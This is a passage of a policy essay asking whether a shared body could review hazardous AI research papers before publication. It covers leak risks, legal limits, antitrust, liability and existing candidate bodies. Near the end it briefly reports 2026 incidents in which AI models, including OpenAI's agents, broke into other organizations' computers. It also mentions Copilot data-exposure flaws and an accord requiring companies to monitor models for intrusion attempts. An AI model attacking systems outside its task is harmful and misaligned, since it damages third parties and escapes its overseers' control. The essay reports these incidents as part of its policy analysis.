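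Deleting papers soon after a decision limits what a thief can find. Suppose each of eight stored copies has an independent 1% chance per year of getting out. Keeping them for five years gives a 33% chance of at least one leak, compared with 4% for six months. But a clearinghouse needs its records to compare new papers with old ones. It could delete the manuscripts and keep a short description of each on a computer with no network connection. The descriptions would still be worth stealing, and they might be too vague for staff to recognize a match.

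A newer risk is that reviewers may upload manuscripts to AI tools run by outside companies. ICLR let reviewers for its 2026 conference use AI if they disclosed it, and ran two detectors on all the reviews to find any written entirely by AI. Such a check would come too late for a hazardous paper, because the reviewer might already have uploaded it.

Labeling papers "confidential" isn't enough either. In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that its Copilot assistant was summarizing emails despite labels that should have prevented this, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). That bug didn't necessarily show the emails to outsiders. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a separate flaw, since fixed by Microsoft, that could have let an attacker steal emails and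 files through Copilot if a user clicked a malicious link.

The simplest rule would be to keep manuscripts off any computer with a built-in AI assistant and to let reviewers use only an open model running on the body's own disconnected machines. Reviewers would have to use a weaker model, because the strongest ones run on their developers' computers, and one of those developers might compete with the paper's authors.

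## What authority a shared body could have

Even with safeguards against leaks, authors can publish a paper themselves. Whether a review body could stop them depends on its authority. The table lists six possible powers, starting with the weakest.

| Power | Who grants it | What happens to someone who ignores it | Proposal or precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The author, by asking for it | Nothing | The NSA's review of cryptography papers |
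| Published advice | The authors or companies that agree to the publicity | Public criticism | Liang and colleagues' board for access to models; the US biosecurity board |
| Comply or explain | An organization whose rules people already follow, such as a conference or stock exchange | They must give their reasons | The UK's corporate governance code |
| Condition of publication or funding | A conference, journal or funder | They lose the publication or the grant | The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous biology |
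| Contract among members | The members | Expulsion, a lost deposit or a lawsuit | Kolt and colleagues' deposit scheme |
| Legal power | A legislature | A fine, a court order or prison | The US Atomic Energy Act; Jordan's federal committee |

### From private advice to legal power

An author risks little by asking for private advice, because nobody else learns the result. But outsiders can't tell whether the advice was sound or whether the author followed it. A similar complaint has arisen over the US government's review of AI models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary check of the most advanced models for national-security risks, lasting up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). The White House showed AI companies its draft standards in July but did not publish them that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September a group of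 advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A shared body could avoid much of this criticism by publishing its rules and keeping only its advice on individual papers private.

When a review body publishes its advice, people who reject it risk embarrassment. A "comply or explain" rule goes further by making them justify rejecting it. Companies listed in London must follow the UK's corporate governance code or explain publicly why they haven't, and shareholders judge the explanation. A conference could adopt the same rule for a review body's advice. An author might have to describe a dangerous detail to defend publishing it, so the author could give the conference chairs a full explanation and the public a shorter one.

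Conferences and journals can also withhold publication, and funders can withhold money. Crootof suggests that government contracts and charitable grants could depend on a thorough risk assessment. Hagendorff cites a 2003 statement that journal editors may refuse or modify a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefit. Neither approach would affect a company that pays for its own research and posts it online, though a contract could bind that company if it agreed to sign one.

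A law could apply to everyone in the country that passed it. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the largest models to undergo review by independent verification organizations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft it came from proposed fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Trump administration has also considered a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that disciplines American stockbrokers under government supervision. These proposals mainly concern models, and a law that let someone block a manuscript would face a constitutional obstacle.

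### Prior restraint

A government order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, and the US First Amendment makes such orders very hard to obtain. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government won a temporary ban on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and lets the government ask a court to stop its release. The government argued that the Act applied even if a journalist had worked out the design without secret documents. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the article. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would seriously infringe the magazine's rights,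 but that mistakenly allowing publication could help bring about nuclear war. In September a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court had decided whether Warren was right.

AI research has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. In case A, the government could at least point to a specific danger and say when the ban would end. In case B, it would have to show that cheaper training leads directly to some grave harm, and a judge would probably not accept that claim.

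The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private journal can reject a paper and a private panel can advise against publishing it. But advice can become censorship if officials back it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission told distributors which books it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban the books, but it mentioned possible prosecution in its notices, and police officers visited to ask what the distributor had done in response. The Supreme Court ruled the system unconstitutional.

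Conditions on public funding can raise a similar legal problem. In 1991 a federal court struck down a contract term that would have required Stanford University to get government permission before publishing preliminary findings on an artificial heart. The US government has more freedom to choose which research it funds than to control what the researchers publish. Requiring grant holders to consult a review body would therefore be legally safer than requiring them to get its approval.

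### Export control

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and sharing such information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The Export Administration Regulations exclude published information and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons.

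A review body could accidentally cause authors to lose this exception. The regulations generally treat results as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them, so authors who signed a contract to withhold a paper might lose the exception until the restriction ended. The authors might then need a licence to show the paper to a foreign reviewer if the rules controlled that kind of technology. This is most likely in case A, because the rules control some technology for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. Advice that the authors were free to reject would carry less risk.

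The regulations also treat a manuscript as published when its author sends it to a journal's editors or reviewers with the intention of making it public. Sending it to a separate hazard panel might not count, so the panel would need legal advice before recruiting reviewers abroad.

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic concerned access to models rather than a paper. Lau and colleagues report that the order prompted a lawsuit from the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, and that when the Commerce Department lifted the order, it reserved the right to reconsider. The exception for published research therefore gives the company in case C little protection.

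### When rivals agree to wait

Competition law applies to companies that join a review body, even if the government has no part in it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as a plain agreement to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. For most others, they apply the "rule of reason" and decide whether the agreement does competition more harm than good.

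Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it ruled against dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, although the dentists said this protected patients.

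In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development. It allows exceptions if consumers get a fair share of the benefits, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* gives the example of carmakers that worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

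Lawyers disagree about how courts should treat an agreement to slow AI development. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition, according to Clubic. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge expects competition economists to look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks companies would have done better to emphasize joint safety procedures and treat any delay as a consequence of them.

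A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test these arguments. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The subscribers accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Their evidence includes public support from the other companies' leaders for Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. A court could easily decide that praising an essay doesn't amount to an agreement. But if competitors on a review panel voted to delay a paper, the minutes would be strong evidence of one.

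Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes between sharing technical details of a threat, which is fairly safe, and discussing release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology think tank, proposes that sharing information be presumed lawful if it is routine, old enough and combined so that nobody can identify a company. A review body could reduce its legal risk by following these rules:

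- It defines a narrow class of hazards in advance.
- It keeps members' prices, costs, customers, product plans and training methods away from their competitors.
- It leaves each member to decide alone whether and when to publish.
- It admits small companies on fair terms and doesn't let large ones set safety thresholds that keep them out of the market.

Case A raises few problems, because the university group would be warning synthesis companies about a technical flaw. In case C, members could warn each other about the capability but should not agree on a common release date. Case B carries the most legal risk, because the hazard is a valuable trade secret and a delay agreed between competitors would hold back the technology they compete to improve.

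### Guidance and a possible safe harbour

In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break competition law. They have issued no equivalent statement for AI. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they announced an inquiry into new ones. They accepted comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

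Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter about a planned arrangement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the answer often takes months. That is too slow for a single hazardous paper, but a new body could have its standing rules reviewed before it opened. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said in September that AI companies with a concern could have a meeting.

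Officials are more wary of exempting AI companies from competition law. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one. Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

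A bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would give companies a defence in court if they proved that they had acted in good faith and only to address one of six kinds of risk. These include help with biological or cyber weapons and a substantial loss of human control over AI. The defence would cover sharing information, as well as joint delays in developing or releasing AI if companies notified the Justice Department first. The department could still ask a court to stop them. An article in Just Security describes abuse as highly unlikely, though its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal and their organization supports the bill.

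The bill would fit case C well. It might also protect AI companies that helped with the warning in case A. Cheaper training isn't one of the six risks, and a joint delay in publishing a paper may not count as a delay in releasing AI.

### Could somebody sue the body?

If a body cleared a paper and a criminal later used it, the victims might sue the body for negligence. They would have to show that it owed them a duty of care and that its mistake caused the harm, even though the author chose to publish and the criminal chose to attack. US courts have often protected publishers from such claims. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book.

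Organizations that vouch for safety have less protection from liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The defendant in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) was closer to a review body. It was a private, voluntary association that set standards for blood banks and had great influence over what they did. After a patient contracted HIV from a transfusion, New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the association for negligently failing to recommend a screening test.

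A body that only gives advice could still owe a duty to the public if everyone follows its advice. It could tell authors that it had found no reason to advise against publication, but it would be unwise to certify a paper as "safe".

Authors whose harmless paper the body advised against would have a weak case if they were free to ignore the advice. Their case would be stronger if conferences automatically rejected such papers, or if a competitor had influenced the advice. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with links to a leading maker of boiler safety devices used the society's authority to suggest that a competitor's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law, even though it had not approved their actions. A body that let a rival's employee write its opinion on the training method in case B would run the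 same risk.

The body could buy insurance and ask authors to waive most claims when they submit a paper, but a waiver wouldn't bind victims who hadn't signed it. Liability could also help the body. Crootof suggests using liability to encourage safer technology. If authors could be liable for foreseeable misuse, they would have a reason to seek the body's advice and keep a record of having followed it.

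### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems.
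2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits by different standards.

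The accord is weaker than a "comply or explain" rule, because a company that rejects its auditor's findings doesn't have to tell the public. A company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might face a deception claim under consumer law, but it could avoid this by saying less about whether it complies.

There is little evidence yet that the accord has changed what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to bring in their outside evaluators before they signed it. A better test would come if an auditor advised a company to delay a profitable model. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they would need to be as careful about competition law as members of a review body would.

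The accord applies to models, so it covers only case C. Even in that case, the auditor checks the company's own controls, and none of the four layers requires the company to warn anyone outside it.

### Does advice need force behind it?

Advice can sometimes work without enforcement. The journals with the influenza papers delayed publication after the US biosecurity board's first advice, and cryptographers reached agreements with the NSA. But both had other reasons to cooperate, since the government had paid for the influenza studies and had earlier threatened a cryptographer with prison. An AI company with a profitable training method may have much less reason to do so. When authors resubmitted papers that reviewers at the AI conference ICLR had flagged, they usually kept the same methods.

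There is less evidence that compulsion drives authors away. The mathematicians Hagendorff describes said they would immediately publish a way to break encryption, but they might not actually do so. The failed secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device isn't evidence that researchers began hiding their work. Some authors still seem likely to avoid review, since anyone can post a preprint.

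Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of researchers with dangerous papers consult an advisory body, and 75% of those follow its advice. The body then restrains 60% of the papers (0.8 × 0.75). If its decisions were binding on everyone who submitted, it would restrain more only if over 60% of the researchers still came. Binding decisions would not lower the share of papers restrained if they drove away only researchers who would have ignored the advice, but they would if they also scared off cautious researchers who would have followed it.

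A conference or funder could instead require authors to consult the body before posting a preprint, but leave them free to reject its advice. This would include authors who would never have asked for advice, and it would avoid most of the problems with export rules and competition law because each author would still decide alone. It would work for case A, and for case B if the team wanted a conference paper or a grant. In case C, a company that preferred to say nothing would report only if the law required it to. Such a legal duty would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on publication, since the company could still publish whatever it liked.

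## Why no shared body has been established

As of December 2026, no public organization appears to review AI manuscripts from across the field for hazards. Companies could have an unannounced private arrangement, but people who study the subject write as if none exists. Solaiman (2023) observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that researchers had long discussed how to release AI systems safely but had "no standards body or default convener" for those discussions. Navaie was still proposing review committees in July 2026. He also noted that two widely used AI risk management standards, from the US agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, don't require a committee to approve a decision to withhold research.

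### The nearest candidates

Several existing or planned bodies would do part of the job.

| Body | What it examines | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conference ethics reviewers | Flagged papers at one conference | Shared records, and a review before the preprint appears |
| IBBIS | Requests for data that authors have already withheld | Advice on whether to publish |
| Frontier Model Forum | Information about flaws and capabilities from six companies | Manuscripts, and anyone who isn't a member |
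| The new US review body for risky biology | Applications for federal funding | Most AI research, and finished papers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies let it test | Manuscripts |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI | Evidence about AI as a whole | Judgements on individual papers |
| RAND's observatory | AI tools for biology that have already appeared | Manuscripts, and other fields |

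The UK institute could help in case C, because it tests models from more than one company. But it depends on other governments as well as the companies. The Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

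The United Nations created its International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and chose the members in February 2026. Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* describes the panel's job as advancing the scientific understanding of AI and informing UN debates. An author with a dangerous result couldn't ask the panel for advice. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed another body in July 2026, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it would develop benchmarks for AI risk. Benchmarks measure what models can do and wouldn't settle whether an author should publish.

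RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* would be the closest thing to a standing assessor of hazards. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already rated 57 advanced AI tools for biology by their potential for misuse. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity.

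RAND is developing the observatory to keep these ratings current. Software would eventually search the web for new tools, a specialized language model would help with a first assessment, and experts would review the most worrying ones. The public would see summaries, and trusted government readers would see more detail.

A web search can find a tool only after someone has described it online. In case A, the observatory might warn governments about the AI model that designed the sequences, but it wouldn't learn about the gap in DNA screening until the university group published it. RAND also plans a calculator to help developers estimate the risk of their own tools and find voluntary safeguards. They could use it before release, when advice is most useful, but they would be assessing themselves.

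One recent proposal, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), does cover manuscripts. It would require high-risk organizations and researchers to submit their results to "verification authorities" before publication. However, these authorities would be inspectors rather than advisers, because the proposal is about enforcing limits on research.

### What the Partnership on AI considered

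The Partnership on AI may have come closest to founding a shared review body. It held meetings on responsible publication between about 2019 and 2021. On its project page, it described what was in effect a review panel, a pool of experts who would advise on difficult publication decisions. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists, people the technology would affect, and science-fiction writers, who are good at imagining how things could go wrong. An organization such as the Partnership would choose suitable members for each case and have them sign confidentiality agreements, to reassure companies that competitors wouldn't learn about their work. Authors who followed the advice might receive a certificate.

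A survey by the Partnership on AI asked people to rate 13 possible projects on a scale from actively harmful to personally useful. They included a steering committee of experts to guide the field's publication norms and an online platform where researchers could review the risks of each other's papers. Most of the rest were cheaper and less ambitious, such as a set of case studies or a paper on best practices.

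The Partnership on AI's white paper of May 2021 is closer to the less ambitious options. In its six recommendations, the Partnership asked authors, research managers, conferences and journals to improve their own practices. It left advisory bodies for further work, along with the way to sort research by risk and enough qualified reviewers that they would need. The meetings had also revealed wide disagreement. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their remit, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do.

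More discussion followed in 2022, when Liang and colleagues proposed their board for access to models. The following year, Solaiman credited both their proposal and the Partnership's project with making space for debate, and noted in the same passage the lack of a convener. The Partnership's project page mentions the finished white paper but still describes the expert pool as a possibility.

### Eight possible reasons

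The table shows what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Nobody agrees on what a hazardous result is | Shared review begins in areas where the hazard is easy to define |
| There is no owner or funder | A body appears when somebody with money has a reason to start it |
| Preprints make review easy to avoid | Somebody opens a body and authors go around it |
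| Authors gain nothing by submitting | Authors accept review when they get something in return |
| Companies already withhold their results | Bodies were easier to start when companies published more |
| People distrust the largest laboratories | Bodies that the laboratories don't control appear first |
| The legal risk is too high | Organizers make plans and drop them on legal advice |
| Nobody has traced a disaster to a paper | Bodies follow alarming events and deal with similar ones |

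The explanations that best fit the evidence are that nobody is responsible for setting up a shared body and that no disaster has prompted one. Most of the other explanations describe problems a body would have once it opened, and nobody seems to have opened one.

### No agreed definition

The Partnership on AI thought that disagreement about risk made it hard for conferences and journals to develop consistent policies. It contrasted AI with stem-cell research, where journals could draw on an international society's work when they wrote their ethical guidelines. Disagreement about responsibility for misuse makes consistent policies even harder to develop. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language technology researchers believed that professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they had released.

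Practices differ even within a narrow and obviously hazardous area. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these, 57% recognized that the work had dual uses, but only 15% reported concrete countermeasures. Among the 31 papers that recognized the problem, 48% reported no countermeasures, not even general advice for defenders. Withholding code is another possible precaution, and 43% of all the papers did so, but none of them gave security as the reason. A shared body would have no common standard for deciding which of these papers had done enough.

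Other fields have reviewed research without first defining what counts as hazardous. The US biosecurity board had no specific guidelines when it received the influenza papers, and the fission committee of 1940 relied on its members' judgement. An AI body could also have started with a short list of clear hazards, such as ways around DNA screening, and left research on cheaper training for later. IBBIS began with screening data, which fits fairly well with the explanation that the lack of a definition has held back a shared body. But breaking into protected computer networks is also easy to recognize as a hazard, and no shared panel reviews papers about that.

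### Nobody's job

Conferences, companies, universities and funders might all benefit from a shared body, but none of them is responsible for creating one. Suppose, for illustration, that it would cost $2 million a year and be worth $500,000 a year to each of ten laboratories. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000 for that benefit. A laboratory that paid for everything alone would lose $1.5 million, and each has a reason to wait for another to start. Navaie sees a similar coordination problem with his code for safety research, because the first organization to adopt it would be at a disadvantage.

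Conferences haven't worked out how to share confidential submissions even when the benefit to them is obvious. They forbid authors to have the same or a similar manuscript under review in two places at once, because it wastes reviewers' time. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) suggests there were probably thousands of such cases at AAAI, a large AI conference, counting both duplicates within the conference and overlaps with others. AI tools have probably contributed, since they can rewrite a paper in seconds. Comparing submissions with other conferences would help to catch the overlaps, but how far conferences should coordinate while keeping manuscripts confidential is still an open question. Sharing dangerous papers would require much more care and benefit the conferences less.

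Cost by itself is probably not the obstacle, since Anthropic alone plans to spend far more on outside evaluation than a small review office would cost. Microsoft paid for IBBIS's data scheme when it needed a custodian for its own protein study. Sponsors seem to pay when they have a particular problem to solve, but a general review body would mostly handle other people's papers, so its value to any one sponsor is less clear.

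The Partnership on AI is the main evidence against the explanation that only a willing host was missing. It had a plausible design, experience bringing companies and academics together, and partner organizations that could have contributed. It also offered to coordinate experiments with publication norms. If the explanation were right, an expert pool might have opened in 2021.

### Preprints and the author's incentives

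A conference can't stop an author from posting a preprint, and many researchers wouldn't want it to. The Partnership on AI counts the switch to open-access publishing as one of the field's major successes. But it also points out in its white paper that formal publication still leads to jobs, tenure, grants and prestige, so conferences have some influence over academic authors.

No shared body has opened and then failed because authors posted their papers elsewhere. Preprints may have discouraged people from starting one, but that is hard to show. Researchers can also post a preprint and voluntarily withhold parts of it, as Microsoft did with its protein study.

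A better reason for authors to stay away is that caution could put them at a disadvantage. The Partnership gave several hypothetical examples on its project page. A competitor might launch a similar system while a careful team was working on safeguards. A conference might reject the team's paper because the team wouldn't publish its training data. The team might discover a danger halfway through a project whose funder required it to publish everything. Talented young researchers might prefer an employer with no review process, since being free to publish would help their careers.

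A team could lose the race during even a short review. In case B, if each rival team independently needed five years on average to find the method, the chance that at least one of five rivals found it during a two-month review would be about 15%. With 20 rivals, it would be about 49%.

Authors accept restrictions if they get something in return. Microsoft's team, for example, got its paper published partly by depositing the sensitive details with IBBIS. The board that Liang and colleagues proposed would also have rewarded researchers, but nobody appears to have established it, so rewarding authors isn't enough. Developers would also have had to submit to public advice they might not like.

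### Laboratories that publish less

A company that has already decided to keep a method secret doesn't need a panel to tell it whether to publish, and more companies are in this position now than a few years ago. In early 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research. For the previous decade, technology companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor attributed the change to the commercial race that followed the release of ChatGPT.

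Companies have also become more secretive about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI's earlier *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the industry was withholding key information. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without training code.

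These figures don't show how many papers the companies publish. A study by the Stanford professor John Ioannidis and his colleagues counted papers from 317 AI companies worth more than $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives the main results:

- 166 of the companies had never led a published paper.
- 16 companies produced about 60% of the group's papers.
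- The whole group led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, or about 0.1%.
- Only eight researchers at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, had written five or more papers.

The study had not gone through peer review when it came out in July 2026. It covers start-ups and apparently excludes large companies such as Google and Meta. It doesn't show whether the leading laboratories published less than before. It shows that a review body could have plenty to review without these companies, though it might miss some of the most advanced work.

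The timing is also evidence against commercial secrecy as the original reason. Technology companies were still publishing many of their breakthroughs between 2019 and 2021, when the Partnership was considering its expert pool, yet nobody founded a shared body. Solaiman compared releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies had begun to restrict access to their language models after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, but a company can withhold a model and still publish a paper about it.

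Secrecy probably makes a shared review body harder to start now, because the companies with the most money have less use for one. They let outsiders examine some of their work, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026, but a favourable report from those examinations could reassure the public. A company has no similar reason to ask for advice on a training method it never intended to publish.

### Distrust and legal risk

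Academics and small companies have good reason to be wary of a panel run by the largest laboratories. The Partnership warned that review could concentrate power, and that smaller organizations would be at a disadvantage if elaborate reviews became standard. This distrust might keep people from submitting papers, but it doesn't prevent a body from opening. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum didn't need anyone else's approval to sign their agreement.

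Independence from the laboratories doesn't guarantee trust either. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel had named its funders, three governments and a charitable fund, but not the amounts or conditions. It had also published no declarations of its members' interests. They objected that the panel warned about companies assessing their own models but relied heavily on evidence from those companies. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel, only that it had not shown how it would prevent this. These unresolved questions had not stopped governments from creating the panel.

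There is little evidence that legal risk stopped anyone from starting a review body. Competition law makes companies careful about what they tell each other, but the Forum's agreement shows that they can still share information. A university could avoid most of the problem by running a panel that advised authors one at a time, with no companies voting on it, yet no university appears to offer this to the whole field. If legal risk had been the main obstacle, one would expect to find at least a few plans abandoned because of it.

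### No disaster to respond to

Nobody has publicly traced a disaster to an AI paper. The connection would be hard to prove, because criminals seldom reveal what they have read, and a published method may pass through several people's software before anyone misuses it. But without a known case, no conference or company has had to explain why a paper wasn't checked for hazards before publication.

Most of the precedents followed a disaster or a threat. Aviation regulators set up their reporting system after the 1974 crash, and American physicists agreed to withhold papers once Germany was at war. According to the Partnership on AI, the US government created its biosecurity board because of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax attacks later that year. Even a loosely related disaster can therefore lead to a body that reviews papers, since none of those attacks came from a newly published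 paper. The Partnership hoped that AI researchers wouldn't wait for an equivalent event.

Several alarming AI events in 2026 involved models that broke into other organizations' computers, and the responses have dealt with that kind of danger. OpenAI brought in outside investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee models capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing these models and keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually, but neither task involves reading manuscripts. Another pioneer, Yann LeCun, did not sign and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to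 enforce safety standards*.

The IBBIS scheme is an exception because it was set up before anyone had been hurt. But Microsoft's team had a weakness to deal with, and a journal was asking for the data. A near-miss can apparently be enough to prompt a shared scheme if it leaves somebody with a practical problem. For a review panel, the equivalent might be a preprint that researchers regretted posting, though they might not want to tell anyone.

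If governments create the incident body that the scientists want, it could later review manuscripts as well. It would already have staff, secure computers and contacts at the main laboratories. The US biosecurity board advised on the influenza papers ten years after the attacks that led to its creation.
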